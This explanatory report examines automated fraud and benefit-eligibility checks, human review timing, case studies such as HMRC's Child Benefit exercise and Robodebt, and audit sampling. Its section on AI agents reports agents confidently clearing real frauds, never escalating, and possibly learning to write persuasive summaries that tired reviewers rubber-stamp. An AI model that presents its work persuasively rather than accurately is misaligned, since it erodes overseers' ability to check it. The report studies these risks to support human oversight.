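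The third option in the decision stage is for a reviewer who is still unsure. Without it, a reviewer who hedged would leave the parent with no money. Each option requires a reason of the same length, so that upholding the flag isn't the quickest way to finish. If the reviewer first answered "lives in the UK" but then keeps the suspension without new evidence, the case goes to a colleague who sees neither answer. A reviewer who suspects a fault in the matching can use a separate button to report it to someone on duty, who can halt the matching immediately.

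Hiding sensitive details could keep the reviewer from seeing a hospital stay abroad that explains why the parent hasn't come home. She should be able to open a hidden field if she records why she needs it.

No experiment has tested this combination. An agency could test it by randomly assigning files to the old screen or the new one, with planted cases in both. It could then compare how many false flags reviewers clear and how many genuine ones they wrongly clear. A staff member would have to answer the phone as the claimant in the planted cases, since a test on paper alone would not show whether reviewers choose to call.

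## Can an AI agent do the reviewing?

A reviewer using that screen would still have to read the records, compare explanations and write down her reasons. Banks are starting to give this kind of work to AI agents. An agent here is a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that can also use other software, for example to search a database.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes how analysts review money-laundering alerts. An analyst looks at the alert, the customer's profile and any earlier cases. She then decides whether there is an innocent explanation, whether the bank should keep watching, or whether to open a full investigation. An agent might just write up the case for her, or it might also gather the records and recommend an outcome for her to sign off. If it can close alerts by itself, people see only the cases it passes on.

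### A fraud system with an agent in it

Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, built a system that closes most cases without a person. It uses PaySim, a set of 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions, of which 0.13% are fraudulent. It works in six steps:

1. Software maps which accounts have paid which, and counts, for example, how many different accounts have sent money to the recipient.
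2. A model trained only on legitimate transactions measures how unusual each new one looks.
3. A classifier uses facts such as the amount, and can also use the results of the first two steps, to give a risk score from 0 to 1.
4. An explanation method works out how much each fact raised or lowered the score.
5. If the score is between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent investigates. It can look up the transaction, the score with its five main influences, the links between accounts, and the most similar past frauds and legitimate transactions. It then answers "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and gives written reasons.
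6. A rule decides whether a person sees the case.

The rule treats a classifier score of 0.5 or more as a prediction of fraud. A person reviews the case if the agent answers "escalate", or if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Otherwise the agent's answer stands.

The links between accounts did not help the classifier rank fraud across the whole test set, but they did help it catch transfers from invented fraud rings. It caught all 39 of these with the links and 30 without them. That test was fairly easy, because other transfers from the same rings could appear in the training data. For the agent experiment, Sharma used a classifier that included the measure of unusualness but not the links.

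Sharma gave the agent 60 doubtful cases, half of them fraudulent. The agent got 39 right, while the classifier alone got 43 right. They disagreed on eight cases. In each, the agent cleared a transaction that the classifier had flagged as fraudulent, and only two of those transactions were legitimate.

One of the agent's mistakes was to clear a large withdrawal through an account that had received money from nine senders. It did so because the withdrawal resembled a past legitimate transaction more closely than a past fraud, even though the agent called the classifier's score of 0.677 "the strongest piece of evidence". The rule sent this case and one other mistake to a person. It closed the remaining 58 cases automatically, and the agent's answers were wrong in 19 of them. The agent never chose to escalate a case itself. Sharma wrote the rule after seeing the results, so it might do worse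 on new cases.

The even split between fraud and honest payments makes the agent look worse than it might be in use. Only 184 of the 103,165 transactions in a similar score band of the full test set were fraudulent. If the 60 cases were typical, the agent's changes would let through about 37 more frauds in that band, but would also clear about 6,900 honest payments that the classifier would have flagged. The second figure is based on two cases, so the true number could be under 1,000 or over 20,000. Whether the changes are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fraud does compared with a wrongly flagged payment.

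### The case for agents

Supporters of agent review could fairly object that Sharma tested one run of Llama 3.3, a much weaker model than today's best. Their main argument is that a person with 23 seconds per flag can't open an account history, while an agent can read every file without tiring. A bank can also tell the agent to look for evidence that clears the customer, a step hurried staff may skip. An agent could perhaps have carried out HMRC's abandoned payroll check in all 23,794 enquiries.

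Results from computer security give this argument some support. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent recognised 97% of real incidents, compared with a typical 85–90% for human analysts. It dismissed 73% of false alarms, which is within the human range of 70–80%. With the same error rates on the 5,795 flags in the worked example, the agent would miss only about 24 of the 800 frauds but uphold about 1,330 false flags. Compared with human review, this would be much better for fraud victims but probably no better for honest customers.

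Better design may reduce false flags. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a redesigned agent system on 1,247 security alerts. The system changed its initial verdict from attack to harmless in 31 cases, and all 31 changes were correct. It missed seven attacks.

The claim that agents read everything is weaker. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a few known transfers from each of 24 cryptocurrency cases and asked it to trace the rest of the money, with a limit of 50 rounds of searching. On average, 81% of the transfers it named were relevant, and it found 60% of all the relevant ones. In the three largest cases, it found under 2% of the relevant transfers because it stopped after retrieving only a small part of the records.

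It could also list far too many transfers and accounts. In the Bitpoint case it listed 648 transfers, of which earlier researchers had labelled 49 as part of the theft. Only about 1% of the account addresses in its list were correct. The labels may be incomplete, but a company that froze every account on such a list would probably hurt many people who had nothing to do with the theft.

Much of the time an agent saves comes from cases that no person reads. In one scenario from the phishing trials, Bono estimates that analysts with an agent found about four times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without one. Letting the agent close harmless reports by itself accounted for 87% of the gain, and showing analysts its verdicts accounted for the other 13%. A bank that has a person read every file after the agent will therefore lose most of the time saved.

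### Mistakes the agent shares with the classifier

An agent is most useful as a reviewer if it catches the mistakes of the system that raised the flag. Sharma's totals show how often it did:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | 37 | 6 |
| **Classifier wrong** | 2 | 15 |

Of the 60 cases, the classifier got 17 wrong and the agent got 21 wrong. Both were wrong in 15 cases, compared with about six (17/60 × 21/60 × 60) if their mistakes had been unrelated. Sending every disagreement to a perfect human reviewer would still have left those 15 mistakes.

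Sharma points out that all the agent's evidence came from the same classifier and data, so it had little chance of doing much better. A newer model wouldn't remove that limit. GPT-6 Astra had the same trouble with the flawed enforcement records in the courier task.

An agent that can search only airline data will find no return flight for the parent who came home through Dublin, which is the same gap that caused the flag. Payroll or school records might show that she is back. If the agent can also see how staff decided similar cases, it may repeat their mistakes.

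Missing records are especially likely to mislead an agent. Before the redesign, the security agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* often dismissed real attacks when their searches returned nothing. A benefits agent could make the opposite mistake and treat an empty payroll search as proof that a parent has left their job. The deployer should make the agent report that a search failed rather than treat the failure as evidence.

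### A summary in place of the file

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a language model in a more limited way. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. A classifier scores customers using 280 facts. The language model then turns the ten most influential facts into a short summary of the case, and an analyst reviews every flagged customer before the bank acts.

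In some of the few published figures from live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, but unconfirmed alerts fell from about 82 to about 33, and the bank now finds roughly twice as many money mules.

The improvement may well be real, but an alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, and the analyst has just read a fluent account of why the customer looks guilty. The format that Zhang and colleagues describe has places for red flags, reasons and evidence, but none for an innocent explanation. If the summaries persuaded analysts to confirm weak cases, the confirmation rate would rise too. Those confirmations also go back into the training data, although police seizure orders provide some labels from outside the bank. OCBC could test whether the summaries sway analysts by withholding the summary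 from a random share of alerts.

In Sharma's experiment, the agent overturned six correct decisions and gave coherent reasons each time, so good writing was no guide to accuracy.

Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators assessed AI drafts of suspicious activity reports, which banks send to the authorities when they suspect a crime. They rated the drafts 70% complete and put the time saved at 61%. An investigator who knows the case can add what the draft leaves out, but someone who has read only the draft may not know that anything is missing.

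### Reviewers who lose the skill to check

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, searches and text faster than anyone can read them. It keeps asking for approval, so people stop paying attention to what they approve. Because they no longer do the work, they also get worse at noticing when it goes wrong. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less ready its operators are to step in when it fails.

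They add that the agent may also get worse if its developer trains it on people's approvals, because it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept.

Most of the evidence cited here comes from other kinds of work. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. The programmers are a reasonable comparison for fraud reviewers who trust a summary, but the essay writers are a much poorer one. Neither study measures how a reviewer's accuracy changes after a year of working with an agent.

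One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They also answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, arguing that reading an explanation takes the same attention that reviewers are already losing.

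Their worry seems most serious for new staff who, unlike the Allegheny screeners, have never done the work unaided. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends on knowing when not to trust machine-generated intelligence, which is hard to learn without handling raw records.

The most direct remedy is regular practice without the agent. If people used the original records to review one in twenty of the 5,795 flags, the work would take about 24 hours at five minutes per flag, and the bank could compare their answers with the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing the agent's summary with the log of what it did, and tracking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

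### Which steps regulators would leave to people

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It suggests that firms decide which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, such as payments above a certain value. It also suggests investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations. Under the guidance, AI may do some of the monitoring, but the firm remains accountable.

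The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version in October. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The practices it recommends are voluntary, and each firm chooses its own triggers.

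*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider overall accountability more important than individual approvals, a position close to the fourth view.

American banks have less guidance. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies revised their guidance on managing the risks of models but left out generative and agentic AI, as Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu used to run the agency that supervises national banks. Their working draft proposes a standard record of what each agent may do and what limits it, with each bank deciding which actions to permit and prohibit. In one example, an agent closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trading, with written reasons, and passes any unknown pattern to a person. A bank's claim that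 people supervise the agent would fail if its logs showed them approving its decisions by reflex.

Letting an agent dismiss alerts poses more risk to crime detection than to customers. An honest customer benefits when an agent dismisses a false alert, and is harmed when the bank freezes or closes her account. A bank could reasonably let an agent dismiss low-value alerts while people recheck a random sample, and still require a person's approval before any adverse action. An agent's approval doesn't count as human involvement under Article 22 or the UK's 2025 Act, so a bank that closed accounts on an agent's approval alone would have to meet the legal conditions for automated decisions.

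The case for keeping a person involved in filing suspicious activity reports is stronger than it may seem, because the bank usually can't tell the customer about the report, so the customer can't correct it. The investigator who signs the agent's draft may be the last person able to notice that it describes an innocent payment, and can do so only after reading the records behind it.

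## What changes when a check is moved from before the action to after it

The first view requires a check before an agency acts against someone, while the third allows the check to come afterwards. Four benefit programmes offer evidence on what this timing changes: British Child Benefit, unemployment insurance in Michigan, Australia's Robodebt and a South African poverty grant. Child Benefit is especially useful because HMRC has run the same exercise in three ways.

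### Three versions of the Child Benefit exercise

In both the 2024 pilot and the 2025 rollout, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. In the rollout, it moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry. It did not change the timing of the suspension until March 2026.

| Version | Before payments stop | After payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, March to December 2024 | Staff search payroll records | HMRC asks the claimant for proof of residence |
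| First rollout, from August 2025 | Simpler checks only, such as whether the claimant has died | HMRC asks for proof, and looks at payroll records before its final decision |
| Second rollout, from March 2026 | Staff search payroll records, then HMRC gives the claimant a month to reply | If the claimant hasn't replied, they get another month to send proof |

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions and that staff suspended the payments manually. A person therefore acted before the harm in every case, as the first view seems to require. But during the rollout, staff no longer checked the records most likely to clear the claimant, so having a human make the decision protected very few people.

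### How many eligible people lost their payments

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible people among those suspended | 1,411 of 3,656 (39%) | 14,156 of 23,794 (59%) |

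The 12% mentioned earlier is the 527 people cleared in the pilot as a share of all the matches HMRC received. In a summary, the National Audit Office puts the number of eligible people suspended in the rollout at over 8,000. That figure appears to leave out the 5,327 people whom the late payroll check cleared, although they had lost their payments too.

HMRC suspended payments to ten times as many eligible people in the rollout as in the pilot, mostly because it suspended payments to 6.5 times as many people overall, and partly because a higher share of those people were eligible.

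By a rough calculation, the missing check accounts for a little over half of the rise from 39% to 59%. If HMRC had removed the 5,327 people before suspending anyone, 8,829 of the remaining 18,467 would have been eligible, or 48%. The estimate could be too high, because the late check was less thorough than the original and may have cleared some ineligible people. It could also be too low, because some people with a UK payroll record probably proved their eligibility by phone first.

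But the payroll check was not enough on its own. Even in the pilot, nearly four in ten of the people HMRC suspended were eligible. Self-employed parents, for example, don't appear in payroll records.

### What else changed

Several other differences make it hard to compare the pilot with the rollout:

- **The look-back.** The Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that a parent would be flagged for an absence that ended before the child was born.
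- **The evidence.** HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone only in the autumn, partway through the rollout.
- **The letter.** People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Other travellers received six pages. Some eligible people may have given up on the longer form, which would have raised the recorded rate of ineligibility.
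- **The staff.** Temporary workers replaced experienced ones.

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) to be careful not to compare the rollout with the pilot, because HMRC had removed the payroll check. The removal is a good reason for caution, but it also makes the comparison worth attempting.

### Why the mistakes took so long to show

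An agency that checks after acting learns its error rate only as cases close, and they don't close in a random order. Eligible parents have a reason to respond quickly, while people who have left the country may never respond. In a September letter to the committee, Marks (2026) gave monthly figures that show how misleading the early error rate can be.

| End of month | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible |
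|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 (to the 27th) | 23,700 | 39% |

Anyone judging the scheme at the end of December would have thought it was wrong about nearly everyone. HMRC made the opposite mistake in mid-November, when it still expected to find about 64% of cases ineligible, according to an internal report quoted in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, by the news site The Detail.

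The final figure is also less certain than it looks. In January, Marks told the Treasury Committee that about 5,600 people had not answered HMRC's letters or calls and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many probably had, but HMRC ends the payments of people who don't respond, so the ineligible group may also include parents who were ill or had moved house within Britain. The number found ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July, after some claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

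HMRC's count of eligible people changed as well. Marks told the committee in January that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible by the end of December, but later gave 12,800 for the same date without explaining the difference. HMRC may at first have counted everyone whose payments it had restarted.

HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the scheme's first seven weeks, then more than 5,000 a week. It realised around mid-October that something was wrong, yet it opened about 9,800 enquiries, two-fifths of the total, in the fortnight from 13 October. People had a month to answer, so HMRC sent thousands of new letters before it could learn much from the replies to earlier ones. Checking payroll first would have given an earlier warning, because staff would have seen how many matches they were clearing.

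HMRC could have spotted the problem in Northern Ireland by breaking the pilot's results down by region. Of the 826 people there whom HMRC investigated in the rollout, 744 (90%) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few for the problem to become apparent. But if 90% of those people were eligible, that would have been about 126 of them, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate.

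### What a month's notice would have cost

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had originally projected savings of £366 million over five years. Marks now expects savings to be lower than the government's published estimate of roughly £350 million.

HMRC suspended payments first, according to the internal report, to protect public money and prompt people to get in touch. The money argument is weak. Child Benefit is now £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each other child. At those rates, paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. That is at most about 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. In return, about 14,400 eligible families could have kept their payments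 while they replied.

A better argument for stopping payments first is that it gets people to respond. HMRC began the pilot by inviting claimants to telephone interviews, but few took part. A parent whose money has stopped has a strong reason to call. The second rollout keeps most of this pressure, because HMRC still suspends payments to anyone who hasn't replied after a month.

HMRC finds the low number of complaints and the small amount of compensation reassuring. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. But people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and those who borrowed from a relative for a few weeks may not have bothered to claim. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long people had waited on average. By mid-November it had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants,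 which left about 3,400 families without a decision.

### Who approved the change

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check. In June, HMRC asked the cross-government board that oversees such data sharing to support a wider rollout, which received final approval in July. HMRC did not tell the board about the change to the check, which it regarded as an internal matter outside the board's remit.

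The board therefore relied on results from a process that HMRC had already decided to change. Its members could have asked whether the rollout would include the same checks, but they had no particular reason to suspect it wouldn't. The board now requires agencies to declare such changes in an annual check.

### The redesign and its early results

Under the process that began in March 2026, HMRC searches payroll records first and gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. The American data-matching law has required something close to this since 1988. HMRC also uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC started with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one.

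By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the person ineligible in almost half of those it closed. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% includes people cleared by payroll records, who are now cleared in advance and left out of the new figure. Without those 5,327 people, the first rollout's rate would be about 51%. The new process therefore doesn't yet seem better at finding ineligible people than the old one with its payroll check restored, though most of the new cases are still open. Its clearest advantage is that eligible people can keep their money while they reply.

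HMRC has since made the new process routine. It is considering a longer look-back to recover some of the lost savings, with safeguards against the errors the last extension caused. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further parliamentary inquiry into how government manages the risks of new methods like this one.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

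Michigan offers something closer to a direct comparison of decisions made with and without staff. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared people's claims with employers' records. Until August 2015, the agency let the system find people guilty of fraud without human review.

When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. People could appeal, but some first heard of the accusation when the state took their money.

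The agency later re-examined its fraud findings and reported in 2017 that about 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some involvement. If the automated findings had been wrong only as often as the others, about 16,500 fewer people would have been falsely accused.

Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have handled those with clearer evidence. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a few clicks. An agency that wrongly accuses 44% of people still has a very poor process, so the difference is only modest support for human review. Some people whose fraud findings were withdrawn still owed money, because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

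Correcting the harm took years. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Before Robodebt, staff at Australia's welfare agency looked into differences between people's reported earnings and their tax records, and could ask an employer for payslips. Under the new online system, the agency largely stopped this work and told current and former claimants to explain the differences themselves. If they didn't provide the details, software spread their annual income evenly over the year, or over the period when they had worked.

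This averaging was a serious problem because the benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. He correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. If the software spreads his income over the whole year, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, it calculates his debt as follows:

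- Annual income: 13 × $2,000 = $26,000
- Average per fortnight: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425
- Supposed debt: 13 × $425 = $5,525

Payslips could prove that a person owed nothing, but some Robodebt notices concerned work from several years earlier. By the time those notices arrived, many people had thrown away their payslips or their employer had closed. The agency had legal powers to request the records and was much better placed to get them. A check made years later can therefore be weaker than an earlier one, even if the person responds at once.

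Dropping the manual work also let the agency pursue far more people. It had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its peak the new system started about that many cases every week.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the proposed averaging would need a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one. It also heard from the mothers of young men who had taken their own lives after receiving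 debt notices.

Robodebt is strong evidence that repayment can come too late, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Averaging income was unlawful and inaccurate, and would still have been if staff had approved every debt in advance. Asking employers earlier would have prevented many of the errors, mainly because real figures would have replaced the average.

### South Africa's relief grant

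South Africa began paying its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to people with almost no other support. The grant is now R370 a month, about US$23. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases for other income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the automated result as final.

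The bank check could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Staff could find this out by asking, but instead the applicant is refused first and has to appeal online, which is difficult without a phone or internet access. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that without human review the system can't take account of how people in informal work live.

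According to Gaffley, the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. This drop doesn't show how many people the bank check wrongly excluded, because the switch to online-only applications would also have kept people out.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The judge, Leonard Twala, also found that the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*).

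The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The National Treasury argued that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or digital skills. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

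The groups that brought the case told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. If these figures, which come from one side of the case, mean that a third of refusals are wrong, a working appeal process should overturn far more than 1% of the refusals it reviews, unless most people who appeal are ineligible. More likely, appeals repeat the original check or require evidence that poor applicants can't provide. In that case, South Africa formally has a check after the refusal, but it doesn't work as one.

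### Why these cases are not a controlled test

The four cases point in the same direction, but in each of them something other than timing could explain much of the result.

| Case | Result without an adequate earlier check | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit | 59% of the people suspended were eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot | A longer look-back, different forms, telephone evidence and less experienced staff |
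| Michigan | About 85% of automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those involving staff | Staff may have handled different kinds of cases |
| Robodebt | The government unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people | Averaging was a bad method whenever the check took place |
| South African grant | The applicants in the case allege a 33% error rate | Online-only applications, and figures that the government may dispute |

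These cases are also well known because they went badly. A late check that works, such as when a bank freezes a payment, phones the customer and releases the money an hour later, doesn't lead to a Royal Commission. The four cases therefore can't show how often late checks fail, and they provide little evidence about payments, where waiting can make the money impossible to recover.

The four examples are more informative about how late checks fail. In all four, the person affected had to find out about the decision and produce the evidence, sometimes with no income in the meantime. In Child Benefit and Robodebt, skipping the earlier work also let the agency open cases much faster than it could correct them. An agency could avoid the second problem, even if it still acts before checking, by opening no more cases each week than its staff can resolve.

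HMRC could have run a proper test by randomly dividing its matches into two groups. It would have suspended payments to one group at once and given the other a month's notice, using the same look-back, letters and standard of evidence for both. It could then have compared how many people replied, how much money it lost and how many eligible families went without payments. But HMRC would now struggle to justify such a trial, because it would have to stop some eligible families' payments on purpose to protect a sum that was probably under £2 million across the first rollout.

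## What an audit can and cannot find

The early figures for HMRC's rollout were misleading because the first cases to close were unlike the rest. An audit can go wrong in the same way if it relies on whatever outcomes are on record. A deployer that automates the clear cases needs audits to set its thresholds, and one that acts first needs them to find the mistakes that nobody appeals. A council needs them to decide whether to keep using a system.

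### Why a poor system can look accurate

Suppose two agencies each pay 10,000 claims. Each agency's system flags 200 claims, and investigators correctly find fraud in 60 of those. Neither agency investigates the other 9,800.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds among the 200 flagged claims | 60 | 60 |
| Frauds among the 9,800 cleared claims | 40 | 400 |
| Share of fraud caught, according to the agency's records | 100% | 100% |
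| Share of fraud actually caught | 60% | 13% |

Both agencies have identical records. If they count every cleared claim as honest, both can report that the system was right about 98.6% of claims. But a random check of 500 cleared claims would find about two frauds at agency A and about 20 at agency B.

Selective labels can hide either kind of mistake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return for trial. Selective labels mostly hide missed fraud in benefits and wrongful blocks in payments.

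### Retraining on cases the system chose

Retraining on these records can make a system worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example that can be applied to a lender. Every applicant would repay, but only one in ten has a certain trait. The lender's model has one adjustable weight, which can count the trait in an applicant's favour or ignore it.

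If the weight starts above zero, the lender accepts only people with the trait, and all of them repay. Retraining on those customers pushes the weight to its maximum. If the model had been trained on everyone's outcomes, the best weight would have been zero, and the lender would have accepted everybody. Real models are less restricted, but collecting more outcomes from the same customers wouldn't have corrected this one.

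Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, found a similar problem in simulated insurance claims. Two characteristics contributed equally to the chance of fraud, and the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted chance. It therefore kept choosing claims with the highest possible value of both characteristics. After 1,000 investigations it knew how likely such claims were to be fraudulent, but its estimates of each characteristic's contribution had settled on the wrong values.

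The estimates settled around the right values when the insurer chose claims to investigate at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, so a claim with a 30% chance was three times as likely to be investigated as one with a 10% chance. This lets an insurer learn while still concentrating on suspicious claims, though Revelas and colleagues have not proved that it always works.

The US tax agency, the IRS, selects some audits to collect unpaid tax and runs separate ones for research. The research audits cover a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, according to a 2019 figure in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). The IRS draws this sample from separate groups of taxpayers and weights the results to represent the whole country. These audits have revealed new kinds of non-compliance, but the IRS has been running fewer of them and has been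 under pressure to cut the number further.

### Checking cases from every group

A deployer can avoid the worst of these problems by checking some cases at random, whatever the system decided. It needs a separate sample from each group:

- **Automatic approvals.** Investigate them as if the system had flagged them, to find missed fraud.
- **Automatic blocks.** Contact the person and look for evidence that would clear them, to find false positives.
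- **Cases that reviewers decided.** Have someone else decide without seeing the first answer, and let them gather new evidence.

Auditors need evidence from outside the original file. An auditor who sees only airline data will wrongly agree that the parent who came home through Dublin never returned. Random checks also trouble honest people, so an agency should search its own records before contacting anyone and keep paying while it checks.

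A bank could estimate how many blocked payments were legitimate by letting a small random share of the low-value ones through and seeing whether anyone reports fraud. It would have to refund any victims.

The EDPS checklist recommends sampling decision logs across different outcomes, and gives 10% as an example rate. A fixed percentage is a poor way to set sample size, because precision depends mainly on the number of cases sampled. A 10% sample is only 50 cases for an office that makes 500 decisions, but 100,000 for a bank with a million payments, which is probably far more than the bank needs.

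### How many cases to check

An auditor who finds no errors in *n* random cases can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

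To show that fewer than 0.1% of automatic approvals are fraudulent, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases with known outcomes and no errors among them. Allowing for one error raises the number to about 4,700, and allowing for two raises it to about 6,300. The auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed errors in advance, because extending the sample after each error until the result looks good would weaken the guarantee.

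In the worked example of rare fraud, the system approved 994,205 payments, of which 200 were fraudulent. That is an error rate of 0.02%, well within a limit of 0.1%. Even so, if the test allowed no frauds in a sample of 3,000 payments, the system would have a 45% chance of failing. Checking the sample at five minutes per payment would take 250 hours, compared with 483 hours to review all the flags.

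The limit can also be too generous. Only 0.1% of the payments in the example were fraudulent, so a bank that approved every payment would have an error rate of 0.1%. Passing the test would show only that the system was better than no system.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every fraud. If they miss one in five, they need about 3,750 error-free cases instead of 3,000. The deployer also needs a full sample for each group it wants to make a claim about, so proving the same limit for each of four age groups would take about 12,000 cases.

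Wrongful blocks take far fewer checks to detect when they are common. At the bank that relied on complaints, a random check of 60 of the 5,795 automatic blocks would have found about 52 mistakes. From complaints alone, the bank might have believed that only 4% of the blocks were wrong.

### Automation that depends on recent audits

An audit can also become outdated, because outcomes take time to arrive and fraudsters change their methods. In August 2026, Deng proposed a way to allow automation only where recent random audits support it. The deployer provides:

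- a fixed risk score and a list of possible thresholds;
- the highest error rate it will accept for automatic approvals, and another for automatic blocks;
- the share of cases it will audit, and how long outcomes take to arrive;
- an allowance for how fast the error rate might rise;
- the amount of review its staff can handle.

In each period, such as a day, the method then works as follows:

1. Select cases for audit at random, giving each the same chance.
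2. Use only the outcomes that have already arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window chosen beforehand, and work out the average age of the evidence.
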